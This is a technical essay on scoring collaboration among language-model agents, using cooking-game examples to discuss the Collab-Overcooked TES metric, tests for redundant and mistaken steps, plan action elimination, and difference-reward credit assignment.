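If Alice had carried on correctly, her fourth and fifth actions would have scored +0.143 and +0.116. All five actions are equally necessary, since without any one of them no chopped tofu reaches the counter, yet the first scores nearly three times as much as the last. On a run without mistakes, the $n$th action of a plan of length $m$ scores

$$\frac{(1+\beta^2)\, m}{(m + \beta^2 n)(m + \beta^2 (n-1))},$$

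which shrinks as $n$ grows. The same $\beta^2$ that makes extra actions costly causes the decline. With $\beta = 0$, every action would score $1/m$.

Scores also depend on the length of each cook's list. In the pumpkin soup, Alice scores 0.241 for picking up the pumpkin, while Bob scores 0.062 for delivering the soup. Total scores don't show who contributed more, because each cook's total is 1 after a perfect run, whether the plan gave that cook two actions or seventeen.

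Penalties, by contrast, grow as Alice matches more steps. In the tofu task, a useless action doesn't lower the score if she has yet to match any, because the numerator is still zero. The same action lowers the score by 0.043 after one correct step and by 0.087 after all five. An evaluator who ranked mistakes by penalty would conclude that the worst ones happen near the end of a run.

The sign is more dependable. Suppose there is one reference and the cook takes one action. If the action matches the next line of the reference, both $D$ and $n$ go up by one, and TES rises whenever $m + \beta^2(n - D) > 0$, where $n$ and $D$ are the values before the action. This is always true, since a cook can't have matched more actions than it has taken. If the action doesn't match, only the denominator grows, and TES falls or stays at zero. A positive sign therefore means only that the action was the next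 one in the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$, so an evaluator who uses only signs could get the same answers by using the reference as a checklist.

This no longer holds if the evaluator scores several actions together, which can happen when a request names more than one. After three correct tofu steps, a bundle of one correct action and one useless one raises TES from 0.741 to 0.800, so the bundle counts as a success. Adding a second useless action lowers TES to 0.731, and the bundle fails. After only one correct step, a bundle could include five useless actions and still raise TES. Scoring the actions in a request one at a time is safer.

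### Scoring a request

Collab-Overcooked can also score some of the cooks' messages to each other, which a count of recipe steps can't do. To score a request, the evaluator adds the requested actions to the partner's history and checks whether the partner's TES would rise. If Bob asks Alice to pick up a pumpkin, the evaluator adds that action to Alice's history and compares the result with Alice's list, not Bob's. It scores the request whether or not Alice complies.

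The response gets a separate score, based on the actions that Alice actually chooses. Two rates then count how often each kind of score is positive. For a dish that requires $N$ collaborations,

$$\text{IC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{ITES}(a_{\text{req}}^{(i)}, h_p) > 0\big], \qquad \text{RC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{ITES}(a_{\text{resp}}^{(i)}, h_p) > 0\big],$$

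where $h_p$ is the history of the partner who receives the request, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. IC stands for Initiating Capability and RC for Responding Capability.

In games played by the model DeepSeek-V3, a request sometimes failed while the response to it succeeded, or the reverse. In one game, Bob asked Alice to cut a pumpkin but forgot to ask her to put it on the chopping board first, so his request failed. Alice noticed the omission and added the missing action, and her response succeeded. In another, Bob correctly requested a cauliflower, but Alice got the name of the ingredient dispenser wrong, which blocked everything she had planned after it. In a third, Bob again left out the chopping board, this time for an eggplant. Alice copied his request word for word, and both the request and the response failed.

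RC therefore measures whether the responder advanced the dish, not whether it did what the chef asked. An assistant that obeys a careless chef gets a low RC. Sun and colleagues found that responses tended to be correct when the requests were. A fair comparison of two assistants would have to give both the same requests.

These scores cover little besides requests for specific actions. If Bob warns Alice that the oven is slow, or explains the whole recipe so that she can plan ahead, he hasn't requested an action that the program can add to her history.

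### What the scores found

The first version of the study, from February 2025, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and several sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Each team attempted every dish ten times. Most models with 14 billion parameters or more had a higher RC than IC, so they were better at answering requests than at making them. Both rates fell at a similar pace for every model as the dishes got harder, and success rates fell too. GPT-4o delivered 94% of dishes at level 1 and 4% at level 6, while DeepSeek-R1, the best of the group, went from 100% to 30%.

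Ten human volunteers, working in pairs, were nearly perfect at every level. They received the same information as the models through a more convenient interface, and each pair cooked two randomly chosen dishes per level. That information is therefore enough to cook the hard dishes.

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between RC and IC to training that makes models good at following instructions, but the design of the kitchen would produce some of the gap anyway. To make a correct request, Bob has to read the recipe, break a step into actions, remember what Alice has already done and pick what comes next. Alice receives those actions already written as game commands, so a person would probably also make more mistakes in Bob's role than in hers.

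A follow-up experiment looked at where in a dish the requests go wrong. Sun and colleagues took the five actions that Alice performs to get a sliced ingredient onto the counter in level 3 dishes. For each action they picked five situations from recorded games in which it was the right thing to do next, and they prompted four models 20 times in each situation. An ITES above zero counted as success. All four models did well on the first action and worse on the later ones. (The researchers also sorted the failed requests by hand into premature, repeated and irrelevant ones.)

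They then rewrote the recipe to put each of the five actions on its own line. Results improved, but the models still did worse on later actions. When they moved the required action to the top of the recipe, most of the decline disappeared. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models favor whatever comes early in a sequence and lose track of their position in a long one. The last result fits that explanation, but it doesn't show that the models tracked the dish any better, since a model that always requested the first line of the recipe would have passed.

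These models all date from early 2025 or before. Sun and colleagues extended the comparison to 13 models in their November 2025 version and still found weaknesses in starting collaboration and adapting during a task. Current models are much stronger at long tasks, so the early success rates are a poor guide to what a team could do in this kitchen today.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, used the same dishes under easier rules. Both cooks could reach every station, both had the recipe, and there was no request action. Teams of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, had 50 steps to deliver as many dishes as they could. Yuan and colleagues report that teams delivered at least one dish in almost every run with every prompting method tested, so they compared the methods by dishes per run.

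Their averages show that the hard levels were an exception. Teams using ReAct, a basic prompting method in which the model reasons briefly before each action, averaged 0.60 dishes over 15 runs at level 5. That is nine dishes in total, so teams delivered nothing in at least six runs. Teams using Yuan and colleagues' own method, in which each cook works out a division of labor from what both can see, averaged 1.67.

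These results can't show whether models have become better at asking for help, because the agents had no way to ask. They also can't separate the effect of a newer model from that of the open kitchen, the shared recipe or the different time limit. In an open kitchen, one capable agent could make every dish while the other did nothing.

*CollabBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also includes a cooking game, but it scores teams by their game results and by how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the agent seems. Scores in the cooking game dropped by 23.1% when simulated partners with different personalities replaced uniform ones. IC scores every request as if the partner had carried it out, so it would not reflect any part of such a drop that came from partners ignoring good requests.

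### Valid orders that the reference leaves out

A reference trajectory fixes the order of a cook's actions, but many tasks allow some actions to be done in a different order. Sun and colleagues allow several references for a dish, for instance when two ingredients can come in either order, and the program uses whichever gives the highest score. They say the method assumes someone can list all the references, and that in a more complicated environment an evaluator could list only representative ones, which would bias the scores.

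Their own example has this problem. They say baked pumpkin soup has only one route, so they give it a single reference. But Alice could also fetch the dish first, put it on the counter, which has room for three things, and then deal with the pumpkin. Bob would get his slices a little later, but the time limit leaves some slack for that.

Alice's first two actions would each score 0, since the reference begins with the pumpkin. She would then match its first five actions. The last two are picking up a dish and putting it on the counter, which she did too early for them to count. Her final TES would be 5/7, or 0.714, even though she had performed exactly the seven actions in the reference. If Bob had asked for the dish first, his request would have counted as a failure.

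Adding a second reference that starts with the dish would help only if Alice fetched the dish first. She could also fetch it after putting the pumpkin on the board or after cutting the pumpkin, because her hands are empty both times. Including the order in the reference, there are four valid orders for a list of seven actions. A level 6 dish has three ingredients that each take Alice five actions. If she could interleave those actions freely, there would be 756,756 possible orders, even without counting when the dish is fetched. Most of them are ruled out because she can hold only one thing at a time, but writing out the rest would still be tedious.

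Leaving out slower orders is defensible if the purpose is to measure efficiency, and Sun and colleagues call TES an efficiency score. But it misleads an evaluator who takes a score of zero to mean that an action didn't help.

An alternative is to record which actions must come before others, much as Biswas and colleagues describe actions by their preconditions and effects. Cutting the pumpkin requires a pumpkin on the board, while fetching a dish requires only empty hands. An action would count as progress if the task still needed it and its preconditions were met. One set of rules covers all four of Alice's orders, but someone still has to write the rules correctly.

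### Mistakes that the history hides

TES is computed only from the names of past actions, so it can't reflect that a later action has undone an earlier one. Suppose Alice has picked up the chopped tofu, and four of her five actions so far match. If she then drops the tofu into the blender and blends it, these two actions lower her TES from 0.884 to 0.731.

She can now repair the damage by fetching new tofu, putting it on the board, cutting it, picking it up and placing it on the counter. The first four actions repeat lines she has already matched, so each scores below zero. Only the last scores above zero, and she finishes with 0.637.

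Alice can instead pick up an egg and put it on the counter. This matches the fifth line of the reference, because the command for using the counter doesn't specify what she is holding, and the first four lines are already in her history. She finishes with 0.778. The unbroken-stretch rule prevented this error in the original example only because she had never picked up the chopped tofu.

Repairs like these score 0 under AgentBoard's progress rate. Here they score below 0, and a cook scores higher for putting the wrong food on the counter than for fixing the mistake. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to check the kitchen's state as well as the history, or at least include the object in the action's name.

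### Two cooks following different plans

Each reference plan consists of two lists, one for each cook. But the TES formula picks the best reference for each cook separately, so it can score the two cooks against different plans.

In an open kitchen, this can give a perfect score to a team that is making no progress. Suppose a soup needs a chopped tomato and a pot of water. In one plan, Ana takes a tomato and chops it while Ben takes the pot and fills it. In the other, they swap jobs. If both of them chop tomatoes, Ana matches her half of one plan and Ben matches his half of the other, so each has a TES of 1 even though nobody has filled the pot.

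The remedy is to choose one reference for the whole team. Writing $\text{TES}^j$ for the score against reference $j$ alone, and $K$ for the number of cooks, the team's progress would be

$$\max_j \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{TES}^j(h_k).$$

Under each plan, one cook now scores 1 and the other 0, so the team scores 0.5. That score better describes a kitchen with two chopped tomatoes and no water.

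Collab-Overcooked mostly avoids this error because Alice can't cook and Bob can't chop, so there is only one way to divide the work. A milder version can still occur in dishes with two ingredients. If Alice prepares the pumpkin first but Bob leaves it on the counter and waits for the chickpeas, each may be following a listed order, and neither loses points for the delay.

Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that the error would be common in an open kitchen. In one test, two copies of a model had to collect eight balls from a table in ten steps without communicating, and a ball counted only if exactly one of them reached for it. With identical prompts and no randomness in their choices, the copies never finished because they kept reaching for the same ball. Two copies of one model are therefore quite likely to pick the same job, and separate matching would credit both for it.

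### How waiting counts

Waiting is an action in Collab-Overcooked, but the reference plan for pumpkin soup contains no waits, and Sun and colleagues don't explain how they count waits. This matters because Bob has nothing to do until Alice has finished her first five actions, so if his history included waits, he couldn't get a TES of 1 even in a perfect run.

The results suggest that waits don't count toward TES. At level 1, Alice has only two actions, and she has to do something while Bob finishes the dish. If waits counted, a single one would lower her TES to 0.808, and the two cooks could average at most 0.904, even with a perfect score for Bob. But DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.965 at that level.

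If waits don't count, a cook loses no points for idling until the time runs out. Bob could leave the pumpkin slices on the counter for several turns, and his next action would score the same as if he had taken it at once. Counting every wait would instead penalize Bob for the turns when Alice was still cutting. To tell avoidable waits from necessary ones, an evaluator has to know what the other cook had made available at that moment, and a cook's own list of actions doesn't include that.

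## Telling redundant, premature and mistaken steps apart

An action with an ITES of zero or below was redundant, premature or wrong, but the score doesn't distinguish between these. Improving the team requires knowing which it was, because the remedies differ. The agent should leave out a redundant step and delay a premature one, while a mistaken step indicates that the agent has misunderstood something.

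### Different errors with the same score

Suppose Ben's reference plan has three steps: fill the pot, light the stove, add the tomato. His TES rises with matched steps and falls with extra ones. With β = 0.95, filling the pot brings it to 0.488. If he then adds the tomato before lighting the stove, his TES falls to 0.396, so the action scores −0.092. Filling the pot a second time or throwing the tomato away instead would also score −0.092, since the formula uses only the number of actions taken and the number matched.

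After the early tomato, lighting the stove still scores +0.271, because it is the second line of the plan and Ben has already done the first. Trouble starts with any step that comes after the tomato in the plan. Suppose the plan goes on to adding salt and stirring:

| Ben's action | Place in the plan | TES | ITES |
|---|---|---|---|
| fills the pot | 1 | 0.322 | +0.322 |
| adds the tomato | 3 | 0.280 | −0.043 |
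| lights the stove | 2 | 0.494 | +0.214 |
| adds salt | 4 | 0.442 | −0.052 |
| stirs | 5 | 0.400 | −0.042 |

Ben has done exactly the five things in the plan, and the tomato is still in the pot, yet the salt and the stirring both count against him because they can't match until a tomato goes in after the stove is lit. If he added a second tomato at that point, it would score +0.169, the salt and the stirring would also score above zero, and he would finish with 0.913. The formula would therefore give a higher score to the run with a useless tomato in it.

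Listing Ben's order as a second reference removes the problem, provided somebody thought of that order. Without that second reference, a string of negative scores may have a single cause, so an evaluator should examine the first negative score before treating the later ones as separate mistakes.

### Sorting failed requests by hand

Sun and colleagues sorted the failed requests themselves in their follow-up experiment on the five actions that get a sliced ingredient onto the counter. They labeled a request premature if it would have been appropriate in a later situation, repetitive if it had been appropriate in an earlier one, and irrelevant if it matched none of the actions the dish needed.

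Premature and repetitive requests became more common for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B as the task went on, especially for Llama. This fits the explanation that the models lose track of their position.

Some of that trend would appear even if the models' errors were random, because the number of earlier actions they could repeat grows from zero at the first action to four at the fifth. But random errors would also be premature less often toward the end, because fewer later actions remain. The rise in premature requests is therefore the better evidence that the models lost track of where they were in the sequence.

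The labels also inherit the gaps in the reference plan, so a harmless early request for the dish would still count as premature.

### A definition that needs no reference plan

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, define redundancy without a reference plan. (They are a different group from SkillGen's.) An action is redundant if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing that matters to the task, and meets no precondition of a later step. All three must hold, so opening an empty microwave is not redundant if a mug is about to go in. The evaluator may use only what the agent could have known before it acted. They divide redundant actions into five kinds:

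| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Re-observation | searching a drawer again after finding it empty, while the object is still missing |
| Unnecessary search | opening more drawers after finding the object |
| Unnecessary manipulation | taking an object out of the place where it belongs |
| Failed retry | trying a locked door again without getting the key |
| Repeated operation | reheating something that is already hot |

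Some of the unnecessary manipulations don't fit the definition. Taking an object out of its proper place changes something that matters to the task and makes it worse. An evaluator who wants to separate waste from error needs to split this category in two and count steps like that one as mistaken.

*LAMB* presents a memory for language-model agents that stores competing guesses about what the agent can't see. Ding and colleagues used redundant actions to find out what different memories lose. On household tasks, 16.4% of their agent's actions were redundant, against 34.1% for PABU, an earlier method that keeps a written summary. Well over half of PABU's redundant actions were failed retries, while Ding and colleagues' agent made none. They suggest that a written summary tends to record that an action took place but not whether it failed or why, an explanation that could not have been inferred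 from the overall redundancy rate alone.

In simulated science experiments, however, the new agent had the higher redundancy rate, at 9.45% compared with 4.66% for PABU. It also completed more of the tasks, 83.5% compared with 61.5%. Ding and colleagues argue that PABU's runs ended before reaching the long stretches where redundant steps build up. Even if they are wrong, a redundancy rate means little without a success rate, because an agent that takes one useful step and gives up has a redundancy rate of zero.

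Repeating an action doesn't make it redundant. A task with several objects needs several pick-ups in a row, mining and fighting in games take many identical moves, and an agent often has to look again after something has changed. A retry is also fine once the agent has fixed whatever made the first attempt fail.

### Finding loops in a log

A loop detector therefore has to look for repetition *without progress*. *Diagnosing with Insights*, by Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes one as part of AgentScope, a tool that searches agent logs for ten kinds of failure. It takes two neighboring stretches of $k$ steps,

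$$A_t = (n_{t-k}, \ldots, n_{t-1}), \qquad B_t = (n_t, \ldots, n_{t+k-1}),$$

and asks a language model whether the second repeats the first without moving the task forward. The model compares who acted, what each step was for, what the agent did and what its tools returned. With $k = 1$, the detector can catch Ben reaching for the same empty counter twice in a row, and with $k = 2$ it can catch him alternating between the counter and the pot.

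AgentScope's loop check would probably miss an action that repeats at irregular intervals with other steps in between. AgentQuest's repetition rate counts distinct actions over the whole run, so it includes such repeats, but it doesn't show whether anything useful happened between them. The loop check is also the slowest of AgentScope's checks, taking about 85 seconds in a test on 20 logs, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of possible loops.

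Two related checks concern the end of a run. One detects agents that keep working after giving their final answer, and the other detects agents that stop before meeting the task's requirements.

To test the tool, Bi and colleagues planted failures in successful runs and kept 303 logs in which the planted failure ruined the task. With GPT-4o, AgentScope found the exact step in 30.0% of logs, whereas the same model reading each log in one pass found it in 2.8%. AgentScope named the right kind of failure in 43.6% of logs, compared with 20.6% for the single pass, although a log counted as correct if any of the kinds named was right. These figures combine all ten kinds of failure, so they don't show how reliable the loop check is on its own. The low accuracy suggests that a person should check a flagged step before anyone acts on the flag.

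### Steps after the last progress

A cruder measure needs only a list of subgoals. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, wanted agents to stop when they were stuck, and needed to know how many steps stopping would save. They define

$$RS = n_{\text{total}} - n_{\text{subgoal}},$$

where $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of steps in the run and $n_{\text{subgoal}}$ is the step at which the agent last reached a new subgoal. If an agent reaches its third subgoal of four at step 10 and gives up at step 15, it has taken 5 surplus steps. A run that never reaches a subgoal is all surplus, and a successful run has none by definition.

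Stopping early can also cut off a run that was about to succeed. Lu and colleagues measure that cost as

$$PD = \max(PR_{\text{ref}} - PR_{\text{exit}},\ 0),$$

the agent's progress without early stopping minus its progress with it, or zero if early stopping did better. Progress here is the share of subgoals reached.

They tried two ways of stopping the agent: telling it that it may quit, and having a separate call to the same model decide after every step whether it should. The table shows some results for the separate check, with two Llama 3.1 models in a household world and in BabyAI, a grid world with navigation tasks.

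| Model and setting | Success | Progress | Surplus steps | All steps | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, household | 23.1% | 45.2% | 13.8 | 33.4 | |
| with early stopping | 20.9% | 38.3% | 2.5 | 9.6 | 16.3 points |
| 70B, household | 76.1% | 81.1% | 2.3 | 19.0 | |
| with early stopping | 70.2% | 79.3% | 1.4 | 13.4 | 8.7 points |
| 8B, grid world | 41.1% | 54.6% | 8.2 | 27.1 | |
| with early stopping | 16.1% | 25.4% | 1.6 | 6.6 | 30.5 points |

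Lu and colleagues describe the drops in performance as minor, which is fair for the larger model, but the smaller one lost more than half its progress in the grid world. In the household world, early stopping saved the smaller model 23.8 steps per run but reduced surplus steps by only 11.3, so more than half the steps it saved were not surplus by the study's measure.

The last column overstates the harm from early stopping. For the larger model, average progress fell by 1.8 points but "progress lost" is 8.7, because the measure averages the losses and counts every gain as zero. The gains must have averaged about 6.9 points. When Lu and colleagues combined both ways of stopping, the same model's average progress rose from 81.1% to 84.0%, yet "progress lost" was still 5.8 points. Even an unchanged agent run twice would show some loss if its progress on each task varied slightly by chance. The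 difference in average progress is a better estimate of the overall effect of early stopping.

Surplus steps are useful for deciding when to stop a run, but they are little help in judging individual actions, because the measure depends only on where a step falls in the run. Ana and Ben's evening has no surplus steps because the soup went out, although four of their ten turns contributed nothing to the recipe.

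### Taking steps out of a finished plan

Automated planning is the branch of AI that computes a sequence of actions from a starting state, a goal and a description of what each action requires and changes. Planners can test whether an action is redundant by removing it and checking whether the rest of the plan still reaches the goal. Fink and Yang showed in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (1993) that this test has several versions, and that the obvious ones miss some redundant actions.

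Their weakest version works backward from the goal. An action passes if it supplies something needed by the goal or by another action that has passed. Suppose you have a kettle of hot water and want a cup of hot water. You pour the water into the cup and then put the cup in the microwave. The microwave step passes because it is the last step that makes the water hot, even though the water was already hot. Judges that trace a team's success back from its final action, like the one in AgentWorld, could make the same mistake.

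A stronger version asks of each action whether the plan fails without it. If the kettle is cold, and you boil it, pour the water and then microwave the cup, you can leave out the boiling or the microwaving, but not both. An engineer who tested each step separately and then deleted every step that had failed would end up with cold water. (Two teammates who duplicate each other's work cause the same problem.)

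The opposite error is harder to notice. Consider this plan for a cup of hot water:

1. Fill the cup with water.
2. Empty it.
3. Fill it again.
4. Put it in the microwave.

No step in the plan can be removed on its own. Without step 2, which empties the cup, the cup is still full and step 3 cannot refill it. Without step 3, there is nothing to heat. But steps 2 and 3 can be removed together, so testing one step at a time fails to show that half the plan is unnecessary.

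Testing every group of steps is impractical because a log of 40 steps has about a trillion groups. Fink and Yang proved that finding a version of a plan with no removable group is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every long plan. They also gave a shortcut that works well in practice. It removes one action and every later action that has become impossible, then checks whether the remaining actions still reach the goal. Removing step 2 makes step 3 impossible, so the method removes both, and the cup still gets hot. Nakhost and Müller later rediscovered the method, and *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (2010) gave it its current name, action elimination.

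A check that takes less computation tests only single actions and pairs of consecutive actions. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of planning questions for language models, includes questions of this kind because a program can compute the right answers quickly. The pair test detects that emptying and refilling the cup was redundant, but it would miss this if the agent had done something necessary between the two steps.

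Even action elimination doesn't always find the shortest version of a plan. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) gives an abstract example, adapted here to a dining room. Ana has to get bread and soup onto the table and light a candle. She carries both dishes out on a tray, carries them back, brings the bread, lights the candle and brings the soup. Cutting the round trip leaves three steps, but keeping the first trip and the candle and cutting the rest leaves two. Whether the first trip is redundant therefore depends on which other steps stay.

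Salerno and colleagues find the lowest-cost version of a plan by posing a new planning problem in which each action of the old plan can be kept or skipped. They report that, in extreme cases, half or slightly more of the actions in plans from fast planning programs were redundant.

Teams add a further complication because some of their steps can happen in either order or at the same time. Olz and Bercher (2019), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans*, studied plans that leave part of the order open. They showed that deciding whether even a single action can be removed is NP-complete if the planner may put the remaining actions into a stricter order afterward. Checking whether a finished log works without a step is easy because the order is fixed, but checking whether the cooks could have managed without that step by rearranging their work is much harder.

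### Mistakes and their repairs

The emptied cup has the same structure as the accident in which Ben drops the chopped tomato in the bin and the cooks repeat four steps to replace it. If Ben then cooks the new tomato and delivers the soup, the run has eleven steps, and removing any one of them would make it fail. If only the accident is removed, for example, Ben's hands are still full and he can't pick up the second tomato. But the accident and the four repeated steps can be removed together.

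Those five steps could be the accident plus either the four steps that repaired it or the four original steps. Action elimination that starts at the beginning of the log would remove the original steps, and so count Ana's work on the first tomato as wasted. The accident is the only step that appears in no shortest version of the run. Salerno and colleagues call such actions *always redundant*, and looking for them is a good way to find the step that caused the extra work.

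Deleting steps can't show that the repairs were sensible. The repairs can be deleted only because the accident was avoidable, and once the tomato was in the bin, fetching another was the right thing to do. Ding and colleagues judge each action by what the agent knew at the time. By that rule, the repairs were necessary when Ana and Ben made them, but Ben had no reason to throw the tomato away.

### A procedure

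These ideas combine into four tests for a step that scores zero or below.

1. Delete the step, along with anything that becomes impossible without it. If the team then misses its goal, the step was needed, unless it belongs to a mistake and its repair. To delete a wait, move that agent's later actions forward by one turn. For any other action, put a wait in its place so that the timing stays the same.
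2. Move the step later. If it would have worked there, or would have been the next thing the task needed, it was premature.
3. Ask whether it gave an agent information that the agent lacked and might have acted on.
4. Ask whether a teammate used its effect.

A step that fails all four is redundant if it left the task as it was, and mistaken if it undid something or created extra work.

The log can help with the teammate test. *DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns a team's run into a graph in which arrows lead from an agent's activity to the messages it produced, and from each message to the activity it triggered. The graph also records whether the receiving agent acted on the message, left it for later, forwarded it or dropped it. If every agent that received Ana's message dropped it, nobody used it. Evidence that an agent acted on her message is less conclusive, since the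 message could have been wrong.

Applied to the four turns in Ana and Ben's first evening that were not recipe steps, plus Ben's accident from the other run, the tests give:

| Turn | If deleted | If moved later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben reaches for the empty counter | soup still in time | would have worked in round 3 | premature |
| Ben waits while Ana chops | his next action fails | no use | necessary |
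| Ana takes a second tomato | soup still in time | no use | redundant |
| Ana waits during the delivery | soup still in time | no use | redundant, but she had nothing else to do |
| Ben bins the tomato | less work for both | no use | mistaken |

Both cooks can see the counter, so reaching for it told Ben nothing, and no teammate used the effect of any of these turns.

A failed run often contains several mistakes, and the evaluator has to decide which one to report. The experts who marked the failures in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* generally chose the first. AgentScope instead picks the one that best explains the outcome. Bi and colleagues found that in many cases where AgentScope seemed wrong on those logs, it had picked a later step in the same chain of events as the experts' choice. Reporting the first mistake is more useful for preventing the chain from starting. But capable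 agents often repair their early mistakes, and a repaired mistake may not have affected the result.

### False alarms

Scouting is the most common kind of step that the deletion test wrongly marks as redundant. If Ana needs a tomato and doesn't know which of six cupboards holds it, she will open 2.5 empty cupboards on average, even if she never opens the same one twice. The test marks each of those steps as redundant because a run that goes straight to the right cupboard also works, so the procedure also considers what information a step provides. Ding and colleagues likewise don't count exploration as redundant just because a shorter route turned out to exist.

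Checking is similar, except that the answer is usually what the agent expected. When Ben tastes the soup and finds it fine, the recipe is no further along. The check was still worth making if he would have added salt had the soup not been fine, but it was redundant if he would have served it anyway. A second taste right after the first is redundant too, but a taste after adding salt is not.

Almost every automatic measure scores waiting poorly. Yang and colleagues' graph labels a message non-productive if an agent leaves it for later, though they say only that such a message doesn't advance the solution at that moment. In Collab-Overcooked, pumpkin slices have to bake for three time steps and then cook for three more. A loop detector that checked only the chef's actions could wrongly classify him as stuck during these waits. Moving his later actions earlier shows that the waits were necessary,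 because he would then take raw pumpkin out of the oven.

Insurance is harder to recognize because it does nothing on most evenings. Ana's second tomato failed every test above. But suppose Ben burns one tomato in ten, and the kitchen closes after round 8. If he burns the first one in round 4 and Ana already has another in her hand, she can chop it in round 5 and put it down in round 6, and Ben can deliver the soup in round 8. If she has to fetch one first, the soup is ready in round 9, too late. The spare tomato raises the chance of success from 90% to 99%, even though it looks like waste on nine evenings out of ten. It would add nothing if the kitchen closed one round earlier or later. An evaluator can't tell from a single log whether a step was good insurance, so it also needs an estimate of how often things go wrong.

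A good step can also look useless because a partner wasted it. Suppose Ana puts a chopped tomato on the counter, but Ben cooks an onion instead. The soup fails with or without Ana's tomato, and no teammate uses it, so her step is classified as redundant. To see that it wasn't, the evaluator has to correct Ben's mistake before deleting Ana's step. The soup then succeeds with her tomato and fails without it.

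Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, use a similar correction to learn which kinds of error lead to which others. A language model rewrites the step that contains the earlier error, and the agents' reasoning continues from there. One judge then confirms that the earlier error is gone, while another checks whether the later one is still present. Every tool's output is kept unchanged from the original run, so that any change comes from the agents' reasoning. That makes sense for tracing how errors spread, but it would hide the value of Ana's tomato, because the recorded output would still show an onion in the pot however well Ben reasoned after the correction.

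## Choosing what to compare the action with

The deletion test for redundant steps replaces the deleted action with a wait, which is only one way to define "without the action". An evaluator can also compare the action with the moment before it, what the agent does on average, a team without the agent, or every smaller team the agent could have joined. These comparisons can give the same action in the same run a score of 0, 1/2 or 1.

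Let $a_i$ be the action of agent $i$, $a_{-i}$ everyone else's actions, and $R(s, a_i, a_{-i})$ the team's reward when they take these actions in state $s$. Let $v(C)$ be the value that a group $C$ achieves on its own, with $N$ for the full team. The scores are then:

| Compared with | Score of agent $i$ |
|---|---|
| the moment before | $P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)$ |
| a default action $c_i$ | $R(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - R(s, c_i, a_{-i})$ |
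| the agent's own average | $R(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid s)\, R(s, b, a_{-i})$ |
| the team without the agent | $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$ |
| every smaller team | the average of $v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)$ over all orders of joining |

### A default action

The score against a default action is the difference reward. Its main attraction is that an agent can't raise it by hurting the team. Suppose Ana switches from action $a$ to action $a'$ while everyone else does the same as before. The subtracted term $R(s, c_i, a_{-i})$ doesn't contain her action, so it cancels, and her score changes by

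$$R(s, a', a_{-i}) - R(s, a, a_{-i}),$$

which is exactly the change in the team's reward. Any action that raises her difference reward therefore raises the team's reward by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call a set of scores with this property *factored*, and they show that it holds for every default action, as long as the default doesn't depend on what the agent actually did.

The default still matters, because it decides where zero lies. Take round 3 again, with the kitchen closing after round 5, so that the soup goes out only if Ana puts the tomato on the counter now. Her two options score as follows:

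| Compared with | Puts the tomato down | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | 1 | 0 |
| putting the tomato down | 0 | −1 |
| her average, if she puts it down half the time | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| her average, if she puts it down nine times in ten | 1/10 | −9/10 |

In every row, putting the tomato down scores 1 more than waiting, so a learner choosing between them would make the same choice with any row. But an evaluator looking for wasted steps would reach different conclusions depending on the row, because Ana's action is worth a whole soup compared with waiting and nothing compared with putting the tomato down. Scores for different agents are also hard to compare if one agent's default is doing nothing and another's is competent work.

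The default also affects how noisy the score is. Wolpert and Tumer measure *opacity*, their term for how strongly a score responds to the other agents' moves relative to the agent's own. They found that a default close to the agent's typical move usually gives far lower opacity than a default of doing nothing, because subtracting a typical result cancels more of what the others did. This default doesn't have to be a legal move. For a player with three options, they suggest one that takes a third of each, and they report that defaults of this kind almost always led to better team results than doing nothing.

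Comparing an action with doing nothing also has more practical problems. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, point out that teammates still see an idle agent and have to move around it. If the comparison has Ben idling in front of the serving hatch, the score for his actual action includes the benefit of not blocking the hatch. Some simulators also have no "do nothing" action.

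### The agent's own average

Wolpert and Tumer avoid choosing a default with the *aristocrat utility*, which subtracts the average result over all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by how likely its policy is to choose each one. The score therefore compares each action with what the agent usually does. An agent's scores always average zero when weighted by how often it takes each action, so a cook who always puts the tomato down gets 0 for doing so.

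Training an agent on this score is difficult because the average depends on the agent's current action probabilities. Those probabilities change as the agent learns, so a score computed earlier is no longer its aristocrat utility. The agent has to keep recomputing the average during training.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, do this at every step, using the immediate reward $R$. This takes only modest computation because one agent's action varies while the others' stay fixed. With 20 possible actions, the average needs 20 evaluations, however large the team. If the reward function is unknown, they train a network to predict it.

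COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, applies the same idea to the future. In this 2018 training method by Foerster and colleagues, a critic $Q(s, a)$ predicts the total reward from here on, and the advantage of agent $i$'s action is

$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid s)\, Q(s, b, a_{-i}).$$

Castellini and colleagues' version differs in what counts as the result. It uses the immediate reward, so Ana's chopping earns nothing by itself, since no soup goes out in that round. A learner gives the chopping credit only by adding up the rewards that follow. COMA's advantage includes the soup directly, but it depends on a trained critic, and Moghaddasi found that such critics made the credit 9 to 42 times too large.

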